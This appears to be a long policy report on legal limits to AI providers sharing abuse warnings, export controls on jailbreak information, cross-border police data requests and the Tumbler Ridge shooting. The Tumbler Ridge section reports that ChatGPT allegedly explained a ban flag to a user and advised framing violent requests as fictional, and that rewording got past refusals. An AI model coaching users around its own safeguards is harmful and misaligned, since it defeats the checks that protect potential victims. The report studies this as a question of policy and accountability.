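The bill combines two activities that antitrust law treats very differently. Companies can warn each other about abusive accounts and still compete as hard as before. If they agree to delay releasing their models, they compete less, which is what the Sherman Act is meant to prevent.

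Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as a restriction of output. Courts have given little weight to safety as an excuse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. In a closer example, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers' engineers were allowed to discuss the technology, but the companies could not agree to hold it back.

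On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Public statements in favour of the same policy are usually weak evidence of an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need more. The case does not concern warnings about abusers, but it may still make providers' lawyers slower to approve them.

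Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. AI companies approached both Congress and the regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies asking for a slowdown are the leading ones.

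Supporters of the exemption also have a serious case. A company that is alone in delaying a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival, and Chinese developers need access to only one leading American model to distil its abilities. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, and its backers include the Software Information Industry Association, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Just Security considers the safeguards strong enough to make abuse highly unlikely.

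Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because it is easier to amend than a statute. But the Chamber asked only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the experts' answers are little evidence against protecting warnings about abusers.

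Congress could meet most of these objections by passing the part of the bill on information without the part on delays. It could also add fraud to the listed risks. That version would give the AI companies less than they want but do more for scam victims.

### Whether a warning can be an export

American export controls apply to "items", which include goods, software and technology. The Export Administration Regulations define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. Sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The regulations do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain.

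The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all items subject to US export controls. It added the Chinese providers SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025. In 2025 the department also extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended that rule until 9 November 2026, so a lawyer has to check the recipient's owners as well as its name.

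The US Entity List restricts what a company may send to Zhipu but does not forbid talking to it. A card number does not help anyone develop, produce or use a product, so a hash of one is probably not "technology" under the export rules. The same goes for a scammer's working hours or the address of an attacker's server. A malware sample is software, however, so an American provider that emailed one to Zhipu would be exporting it. The provider should send the file's hash instead.

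Unpublished jailbreaks are the difficult case because they could count as information needed to operate a model in a certain way, and no published rule appears to settle whether they do. The Commerce Department exempts some information about hacking tools when companies exchange it to fix a flaw or respond to an incident, but the Entity List's restrictions still apply.

The department's treatment of Huawei suggests it takes a broad view. After listing Huawei in 2019, it issued a licence that expressly let companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment, which would hardly have been necessary if such warnings never required a licence. A provider that wants to tell Zhipu about an unpublished jailbreak should therefore assume that it needs a licence unless it publishes the information first.

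#### Sanctions

Financial sanctions can be stricter. The US Treasury blocks some companies, which means Americans may not provide them with goods, funds or services. Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that also develops the GigaChat models, has been blocked since April 2022. SenseTime is on a narrower Treasury list, which stops Americans from buying its shares but not from sending it a fraud warning.

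The American law behind most sanctions exempts "information or informational materials", but the Treasury does not apply the exemption to material created for a blocked party. Passing on an existing public report would probably be exempt, but an analysis written for Sberbank's fraud team would look more like a service. Companies can be liable without knowing they broke the rules, so most would ask the Treasury for a licence or send nothing.

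| What an American provider sends | To the French provider | To Zhipu (Entity List) | To Sberbank (blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published threat report | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Hashed payment cards | Allowed | Probably no export licence needed | Ask the Treasury first |
| A sample of malicious software | Usually allowed | Needs a licence | Do not send without a licence |
| An unpublished jailbreak | Usually allowed | Assume that it needs a licence | Do not send without a licence |

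These answers cover only export controls and sanctions. Privacy and data laws may still stop a message that they allow.

### Eighteen days of controls on two Claude models

The rules can change quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to DW. The department had identified possible weaknesses that could allow misuse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

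The department first relaxed the order for a small group of American cybersecurity companies and their foreign employees. After 18 days it withdrew the controls completely. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

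The order's legal basis was disputed. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department cited a rule on military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, but the order restricted foreigners from every country. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have avoided the order under the exception for published software. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, it is unsettled whether existing law lets the government treat a foreigner's use of a model as a deemed export.

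The order covered access to the models and did not mention warnings about abuse. A jailbreak is also useless to someone who cannot reach the model it works on. Even so, a cautious lawyer would probably have held back unpublished details about Fable 5 during those 18 days, including from a foreign engineer at another American company. That would have been an especially bad time to withhold them, since other companies' models may well have had the same weakness.

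The episode also shows that a provider cannot rely on a single check of export rules, because one letter to one company put two widely used products off limits to foreigners overnight.

### China's rule on undisclosed vulnerabilities

Chinese companies also face limits on what they can share abroad. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have forbidden anyone to share information about undisclosed security flaws in "network products", which include hardware and software, with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's own provider. A provider that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours.

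The ministry takes its rules seriously. In 2021, an Alibaba engineer discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a vast number of systems, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product. If it does, Alibaba could tell Anthropic about an unpublished jailbreak for Claude, but could not tell OpenAI or a forum of several foreign companies. Alibaba would also have to report flaws in its own models to the ministry, so if Anthropic warned it of a jailbreak that worked on both Claude and Qwen, it would have to report the flaw in Qwen. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry's reporting system passes reports of flaws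 to organisations connected with Chinese intelligence.

An American provider should therefore fix its own model before it sends a Chinese company a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Sharing a list of stolen cards from a romance scam doesn't raise this problem, because the list doesn't describe a flaw in any product.

### What counsel can clear quickly

Lawyers can approve a warning within a day if it concerns one abuser, contains no prices, sales figures or product plans, and goes to a company that is not on any sanctions or export-control list. The recipient must remain free to ignore it. A provider can write these conditions into a standing protocol with a form for the permitted details, so that investigators need a lawyer only for exceptions. Software can check the recipient's name and owners against the current lists for each warning.

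Some requests cannot be cleared quickly, however well the company prepares:

- **A joint ban or a shared blacklist that triggers bans:** This looks like a boycott, and a Justice Department review may take months.
- **An agreement to delay a model:** No American or European exemption covers it at present.
- **Unpublished jailbreaks or malicious software for a listed company:** The provider probably needs an export licence.
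- **Anything for a blocked company beyond public material:** The Treasury may have to approve it.
- **An exchange that depends on the 2015 Act:** Its protection may disappear whenever Congress misses a deadline.

In the invented case, the competition lawyers finish their review in an afternoon. They find nothing wrong with the card hashes or the description of the group's method, but they delete one sentence from the investigator's covering note: "Let's make sure neither of us lets them back in." She meant it as encouragement, but it reads like an agreement between competitors to refuse a customer. She replaces it with a sentence saying that the French provider will make its own decisions.

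The French provider isn't on any sanctions or export list, so she sends both messages, 12 days after her company closed its 50 accounts. The French team matches the cards to 31 accounts and reads enough of their activity to confirm the fraud. It finds 19 more accounts through shared logins and closes all 50 under its own rules. It replies with the reference numbers of the cards that matched and adds that several accounts had stored photographs of German bank transfer receipts.

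## Answering police requests from another country

In the invented case, several victims have gone to the police in Hanover. A detective traces one victim's transfer to a German bank account and finds that the account's card also pays for subscriptions at the American and French providers. He wants each company to hand over its account records, such as names, payment details and login times, as well as the conversations. He does not know that both companies have already closed the accounts.

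### Preserving the data first

The detective starts by asking both companies not to delete anything, since the answers may take months. OpenAI (2025) says in its policy on government requests that it will preserve a user's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the police ask again. It warns that it might not keep the records otherwise. Preserving data discloses nothing, so a provider has little reason to resist such a request.

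The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its parties to run contact points around the clock that can pass on police requests from another country. It had 82 parties in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

### The American provider

The detective may have to ask a different company depending on where the user lives. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American company serves most others. If the American provider in the invented case works the same way, the detective has to write to its American company because the scammers live outside those areas, even though he and the victims are in Germany.

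A detective outside the United States can ask an American provider directly for records, which the Stored Communications Act lets it give to foreign authorities. OpenAI may answer a foreign order if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with American law and international human rights. A provider can decline, and the detective then needs the American government's help.

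Conversations are harder to get. The Act has no general exception for foreign police, and a careful provider will assume that it covers chatbots. The usual route is mutual legal assistance:

1. The German prosecutor writes a request that describes the crime and the accounts, and has it translated.
2. The German justice authorities send it to the US Justice Department, which checks it against the treaty between the two countries and American law.
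3. An American prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant and must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the accounts contain evidence of a crime.
4. The provider gives the conversations to the American authorities, who send them to Germany.

The United States can refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests. Many requests fail for more ordinary reasons, such as too little evidence for a warrant. American free-speech law can also block a request. Displaying a Nazi slogan can be a crime in Germany, but an American judge would be unlikely to issue a warrant for it. Fraud is a crime in both countries, so the main problem for a German detective investigating it is delay. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. At that pace, the answer would arrive about four months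 after two consecutive 90-day preservation periods had expired.

#### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets police in countries that have signed an agreement with the United States send orders directly to American providers, which may then hand over conversations without an American warrant. The orders must concern serious crime, be subject to independent oversight in the country that issues them, and not target Americans or people in the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024.

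Germany has no such agreement. The EU and the United States were still negotiating one in June 2026 (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*). With one in force, the detective could probably have obtained the conversations within weeks, because the scammers are neither American nor in the United States.

### The French provider

Police in the EU have a faster option under the *Regulation on European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation. Since 18 August 2026, it has let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over stored data. Authorities had begun to do so by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). Many of the national laws the system depends on were late (Conventus Law, *EU e-Evidence Day One is approaching*),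 but Germany had published its own in March (Heuking, 2026).

A German prosecutor investigating any crime can order data that identifies a user, such as a name, a payment card or a network address. Other login data and conversations require a judge and, in most cases, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, such as fraud, which carries up to five in Germany.

The provider receives a certificate instead of the order itself. The certificate names the account, the kind of data and the law the suspect may have broken. It leaves out the case summary and the reasons the order is necessary.

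The provider normally has ten days to deliver the data, or eight hours in an emergency, meaning an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure on which lives depend. When the order covers conversations, the German authority must also notify a French one, unless the crime took place in Germany and the suspect lives there. That exception doesn't apply here because the scammers live abroad. The French authority then has ten days to object, and the provider waits until that period ends or the authority clears the order. In an emergency the provider sends the data without waiting, and the French authority has 96 hours to forbid or limit its use.

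The French authority can refuse on four grounds:

- French law protects the data, for example through lawyer-client privilege or press freedom.
- In exceptional situations, there is specific evidence that the order would cause a "manifest breach" of a fundamental right.
- A court has already tried the person for the same conduct.
- The conduct is not a crime in France, unless it falls into a listed category of serious offences.

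The provider has narrower grounds for objecting. It can report that it does not hold the data, that the certificate contains errors, or that the order conflicts with the law of a non-EU country. If the provider ignores a valid order, the French authority can enforce the order, and member states must allow fines of up to 2% of the provider's worldwide turnover.

#### Whether the Regulation covers a chatbot

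The Regulation covers online services that let users communicate with each other, or that store or process data for users where storage is a defining part of the service. It excludes services whose users can communicate only with the provider. A simple chatbot that stores no user data therefore seems to fall outside it.

A chatbot falls under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation if it lets users message each other, even as a secondary function, according to Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive*. ChatGPT has offered group chats since late 2025. Many chatbots also keep past conversations and uploaded files, but it is less clear whether this makes storage a "defining part" of the service, which would also bring them under the Regulation. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) concludes that lawyers must decide case by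 case. The argument for being outside the Regulation is strongest for an API that deletes each request after answering it.

Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under the Digital Services Act, whose definitions differ from those in the e-Evidence Regulation. No official will tell a provider in advance that the e-Evidence Regulation applies to it. Salgado and colleagues warn that a company may find out only when it receives an order.

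#### Users outside the EU

The detective's bigger problem is that the Regulation's preamble limits orders to data about services "offered to the user in the Union", and the scammers are outside the Union. The French provider could argue that the order does not cover their accounts, even though the company is French and the victims are German. The wording supports that argument, and courts have had only a few months to consider it. If the scammers had posed as German customers, the provider would find the order much harder to resist.

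An unsure provider has good financial reasons to comply. The Regulation protects it from liability in the EU for harm that results purely from obeying an order in good faith, while refusing could lead to a fine. If the French provider objected and won, the prosecutor could instead use a European Investigation Order, under which French authorities collect the evidence for Germany. They would normally have 30 days to accept the request and another 90 to carry it out.

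### Treaties that cannot help yet

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let police ask a foreign provider directly for subscriber information, such as a name and billing details. If the provider did not supply it within 30 days, the police could turn to the provider's government. The protocol does not cover direct requests for conversations.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* takes effect three months after the fifth country ratifies it. Costa Rica became the fourth in April 2026, and the Council still listed only four ratifications among 52 signatories in November. Germany, France and the United States have signed but not ratified, so their police could not use the protocol even if another country became the fifth to ratify it.

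The United Nations convention against cybercrime is broader and would let governments exchange electronic evidence of any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign there. The convention needs 40 ratifications and does not appear to have reached that number. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) call it untested in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

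| Route | What the detective could get | Usual time | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the American provider | Records, if the company agrees | No deadline | Available |
| Mutual legal assistance | Records and conversations | About ten months in a 2013 estimate | In force |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Records and conversations | Days or weeks | Not available to Germany |
| e-Evidence order | Records and conversations | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Since August 2026 |
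| European Investigation Order | Records and conversations | Up to about 120 days | In force, but not in Ireland or Denmark |
| Second Additional Protocol | Subscriber information | 30 days | Not in force |
| UN convention | Records and conversations, through governments | No fixed deadline | Apparently not in force |

### When two laws conflict

The e-Evidence Regulation also binds American companies that offer covered services in the EU, through a representative they must appoint there. If the scammers had posed as German customers and a German judge ordered the American provider to hand over their conversations, European law would require the disclosure, but the Stored Communications Act might forbid it.

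The provider would have ten days to file a reasoned objection, which would suspend the order. Storing the data in the United States would not be enough grounds by itself. If the German authority insisted, a German court would weigh the interests that the American law protects, each country's connection to the case and the seriousness of the crime. With German victims and no American suspects, the court might well uphold the order, but its ruling would not bind an American judge.

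A provider with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $200 million in Europe, while the minimum American damages for 50 accounts are $50,000. A provider that considered only money would therefore obey the German court.

American demands for data can also conflict with EU law. The CLOUD Act lets American police demand data from companies under American jurisdiction wherever they store it, and these companies could include a French provider with an office in New York. But EU privacy law generally recognises such a demand only if it is based on an international agreement. An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove much of the conflict in both directions.

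### How many requests providers receive

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the number of requests they receive, but not which countries sent them. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Requests for records (data given) | Requests for conversations (data given) | Emergency requests (data given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43, or 75%) | 13 (10, or 77%) | 1 (1) |
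| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146, or 65%) | 75 (62, or 83%) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 (not given) | 146 (not given) | 28 (not given) |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7, or 35%) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's total grew from 71 to 794 in 18 months. Its figures leave out demands under American national security law, which it may report only in ranges. It reported between 0 and 249 of these for late 2025.

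Requests for conversations succeeded more often than requests for records in late 2025, probably because a judge has usually approved a warrant before it reaches the company. OpenAI disclosed data in only one of ten emergency requests, which suggests that it does not accept every claim of an emergency. Anthropic received too few requests to support any conclusion about its strictness. Governments sought data on only 63 Claude accounts in a half-year in which the company banned 1.45 million.

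Google and Microsoft report requests by country but combine all their products, so outsiders cannot tell how many concern Gemini or Copilot. The e-Evidence Regulation should eventually help because it now requires member states to collect figures on orders, refusals and response times. The European Commission must publish these figures by member state and type of provider, though probably not before 2028.

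### A warrant for two prompts

In October 2025 Forbes reported on what it believed was the first known American warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent was talking to the suspected administrator of websites for child abuse images. The suspect said he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The agents did not know which account the prompts came from. A federal court in Maine ordered OpenAI to hand over details of the person who had typed them, including payment data and other conversations. The agents had meanwhile identified a suspect from details he had shared about his life.

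A warrant like this makes the provider search many customers' conversations for a piece of text, which is fairly safe when the text is as odd as the Sherlock Holmes prompt. But if the German detective knew only the scam group's widowed-engineer instruction, a similar search at the American provider would return 55 accounts, five of them belonging to the innocent dating-advice business. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the accounts "unambiguously", which gives the company a reason to send such a request back.

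### Checking that a request is real

Criminals also pose as police. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in 2021. The hackers had broken into the email accounts of real police forces, so the requests came from genuine police addresses. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were still sending forged requests from stolen American and foreign government accounts.

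Emergency requests suit forgers because they include no court order for a company to check, and because careful employees fear that someone could die if they delay. OpenAI makes police explain the emergency, why there is no time for a court order, and how the data would prevent the harm. It also requires all agencies to use a portal run by Kodex, a company that vets police users. In 2024 Kodex told the journalist Brian Krebs that about 30% of the roughly 1,600 emergency requests it had handled in a year failed a second check. Some of those were probably careless rather than forged, and Kodex has a commercial interest because it sells the checks, but the figure is high enough to justify verifying requests by phone.

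A provider should verify a request by calling the police at a number it finds for itself, such as the headquarters' main line, and never at the number in the request. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, about one a week, so calling about each one would be easy. For an ordinary request, a provider can also confirm with the court that the judge and the case exist.

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, authorities will eventually send orders to providers over a secure network, with electronic seals. Until then, they may use other channels, and an order may arrive at almost any of a company's addresses. A forger could exploit that confusion and the eight-hour deadline. A provider that cannot tell whether a certificate is genuine should preserve the data immediately and contact the issuing authority.

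### Governments that pursue dissidents

Answering a genuine request can do more harm than answering a forged one. In 2004 Chinese officials asked Yahoo about an email account, and the company supplied information that helped identify the journalist Shi Tao. He had sent a foreign website government instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. A Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo later apologised and settled a lawsuit with his family.

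American law today would not necessarily stop a provider from giving a foreign secret police force a user's name or login address, because these are only records. They may be all the police need. The main protection is the company's own policy. OpenAI requires consistency with human rights norms, and Anthropic says that it may reject requests that are vague or too broad. A provider can also insist that a request go through mutual legal assistance, so that American officials have to examine the case. It should be especially suspicious when a government calls somebody a fraudster but asks for his contacts and political writing and never mentions a victim.

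Both companies normally tell users about a request before they disclose data, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. This notice gives a dissident a chance to object or get to safety, but it would also warn the scam group, so the German prosecutor needs a legal basis for secrecy. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, the authority that issued the order informs the user and can delay doing so.

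#### What rights groups object to

Rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the CLOUD Act because it lets foreign police read conversations without an American judge's approval. The scale of its use has strengthened their case. In the first two years of Britain's agreement under the act, Britain sent American companies more than 20,000 orders, nearly all for wiretaps, while the United States sent British companies 63. Supporters reply that the agreements forbid targeting Americans, and that countries without a lawful way to get data from abroad might force companies to store it locally, where police could seize it with fewer safeguards. That is a good argument for the agreements only if the United States is willing to end one when a partner abuses it.

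European groups, including EDRi, objected that the e-Evidence Regulation would leave companies to judge orders from foreign police. The final text gives this criticism some support. A French authority is notified of an order for conversations, but not of one for a user's name and address. The provider may not refuse an order for manifestly breaching fundamental rights, since only the authority can raise that objection. The certificate also does not describe the case, so the provider would have little information for judging the order anyway.

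The Regulation's defenders reply that a prosecutor or judge must approve each order, and that the user can challenge it in the issuing country's courts. They can also point to the earlier informal channel, described in *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters* (Sachoulidou, 2024), in which police asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Regulation improves on that for conversations, but for identities it would be safer to notify the second country too, at least when the suspected crime involves speech.

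The UN convention worries rights groups most, because its members may include governments that imprison their critics. Its supporters argue that many poorer countries need such a treaty. It lets a country refuse a request that it believes aims to punish someone for political opinions, but somebody has to notice that motive. Its members have not agreed on what part outside groups may play in its meetings. According to Anjum and Abdalla, some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, which would make it harder to name a government that misuses the treaty. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) warns that a January meeting on a further protocol could give Russia another opening to promote state control of information.

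### The invented case: two answers

The French provider calls the main number of the Hanover prosecutor's office and confirms that the order is genuine. Its lawyer notes the doubt about users outside the EU, but decides to comply because the service stores files and lets customers share workspaces. The French authority raises no objection, and on the tenth day the provider sends the conversations, the forged customs papers and the photographs of bank receipts. The detective identifies 23 victims from the receipts, 17 of whom had never gone to the police.

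The American provider also checks the detective's identity, then sends the names, cards and login times for the one account he has identified. It does not mention the other 49 accounts, because he did not ask about them. His request for the conversations goes to the US Justice Department, and he renews the preservation request while he waits.

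## Warning the police without being asked

The American provider in the invented case gave the Hanover detective the records of one account and did not mention the other 49. American law would have let it volunteer the records of those accounts too, as a referral. Public debate about referrals focuses mostly on violence, and largely on one case in Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Reviewers considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but told nobody. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" required by its threshold for telling the police.

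*The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some OpenAI employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, British Columbia makes a further allegation, which no court has tested, that the review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, Canada's national police, and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

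The user opened a second account. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, later read large parts of her ChatGPT history. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that Follman found she had told the chatbot about the ban, and that it had explained the flag and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical. ChatGPT still refused some requests, but she often got an answer by rewording them.

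On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. It discovered the second account only after the killer's name became public, and it has not answered Follman's question about whether its systems had ever flagged that account.

British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack, which is possible but far from certain. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the police had already dealt with the shooter several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. An officer who received a warning from OpenAI could have compared it with that history, which OpenAI did not have. But the police had not foreseen the attack from that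 history, and the warning would have reached them more than seven months beforehand.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter is dated 26 February, 16 days after the shooting. Three of its commitments bear on referrals:

- **Criteria:** A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will treat the risk of violence as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today.
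- **Contacts:** OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police, so that a warning reaches the right people quickly.
- **Returning users:** OpenAI will improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts, concentrate on the most dangerous ones, and periodically check the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

O'Leary also wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria several months earlier, possibly before the shooting. If so, rechecking old bans under the new criteria might have turned up this account in time. The letter contains no promise to recheck old bans in future, although the work would be modest, since reviewers have already identified the cases that involve violence.

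According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), flagged conversations that suggest serious harm now go from the usual review to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

That wording is close to the old rule, so the change depends on how reviewers apply it. OpenAI does not publish how many warnings it gives police without being asked. Other large providers appear to have published even less about when they would call the police.

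### Canada's bill and the lawsuits

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Under the version published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Each provider would also have to file a safety plan with a new regulator. The plan would set out the provider's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how often it had done so, and which forces it had notified.

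The bill would therefore not require anyone to make a referral. A provider without criteria could comply by reporting that it has none. The bill would at least produce the missing numbers, although the public version of each plan would leave out the circumstances of individual warnings.

British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September the province also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). By early December the committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

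Courts in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, may decide sooner whether there is a duty to warn the police. In *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), the analyst Parminder Kumar Sharma counts 38 cases there over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting: seven that families filed in April, 30 from 2 September, and one that British Columbia filed on 21 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were at the school brought the 2 September suits.

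British Columbia relies first on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling. A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he later killed her. The court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person a patient seriously threatens.

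Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the courts on 7 December to dismiss the cases, arguing that it has no such duty because it is not a psychotherapist whose patient has threatened a readily identifiable person. The distinction has force, since a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, and the published accounts do not show that this user named her victims to ChatGPT. But OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures show restraint by the chatbot, but they also suggest that the company had plenty of signals to notice.

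The province also argues that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If that argument succeeds, a provider that promises nothing may face less liability than one that publishes a policy and sometimes fails to meet it. A clear statutory duty would avoid rewarding providers for promising nothing.

### Three thresholds

Under the strictest threshold, a provider warns the police only of an imminent and credible threat. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard, and in Canadian law it means that specific facts need only make something possible, not probable. A fixed legal duty removes most of the judgement, because every provider that finds a kind of material named in the law has to report it.

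| Threshold | Who sets it | Where it applies | The June 2025 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent and credible threat | The provider | OpenAI's rule in 2025 | No referral, as happened |
| Reasonable suspicion | The provider or the law | Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act; the referrals that Bill C-34 would have providers count | Probably a referral |
| Fixed legal duty | The law | Child abuse material in the United States | No referral, because the duty does not cover threats |

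A law can also require providers to warn the police at the middle threshold, as the European law does. How much evidence a warning needs and whether a provider may stay silent are separate choices, but the debate since Tumbler Ridge has tended to treat them as one.

### The American duty to report child abuse material

American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, once they know of it, to the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). A large company that repeatedly fails to report can face fines of up to $1 million. The law does not require anyone to search for the material, partly because a court might treat a company that searches on government orders as an agent of the government and exclude the evidence it found.

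The reporting duty uses the same definitions as the Stored Communications Act, so it is also unclear whether the duty covers chatbots. OpenAI still sends reports, which it says may include details of the user, the child and the material itself. NCMEC reviews each report before passing it to the police. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content, up from 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 947 in the first half of 2024.

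The increase does not necessarily mean more abuse, since a company can also report more because it changed its detection or its criteria, as the news article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* points out. Large numbers of reports can also be of little use. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025, after finding the material in its training data. Amazon could not say where the material came from, so the police could do little with the reports.

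Most CyberTipline reports concern users outside the United States. NCMEC makes those reports available to police in the countries concerned, so a provider doesn't need to know which foreign police force to contact. But the police who receive the reports still have to sort them. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports in 2024 and found almost half of them irrelevant under German criminal law.

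That error rate is for material that is usually illegal in itself and that software can often match to known files. A violent conversation is harder to judge, because any crime lies in the future and the same words might come from someone writing a crime novel. A fixed duty to report violent conversations would probably produce far more false alarms, but it could work for a narrow category, such as explicit threats to kill a named person.

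### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty based on suspicion on hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If such a service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. Like the American law, the Act imposes no general duty to search.

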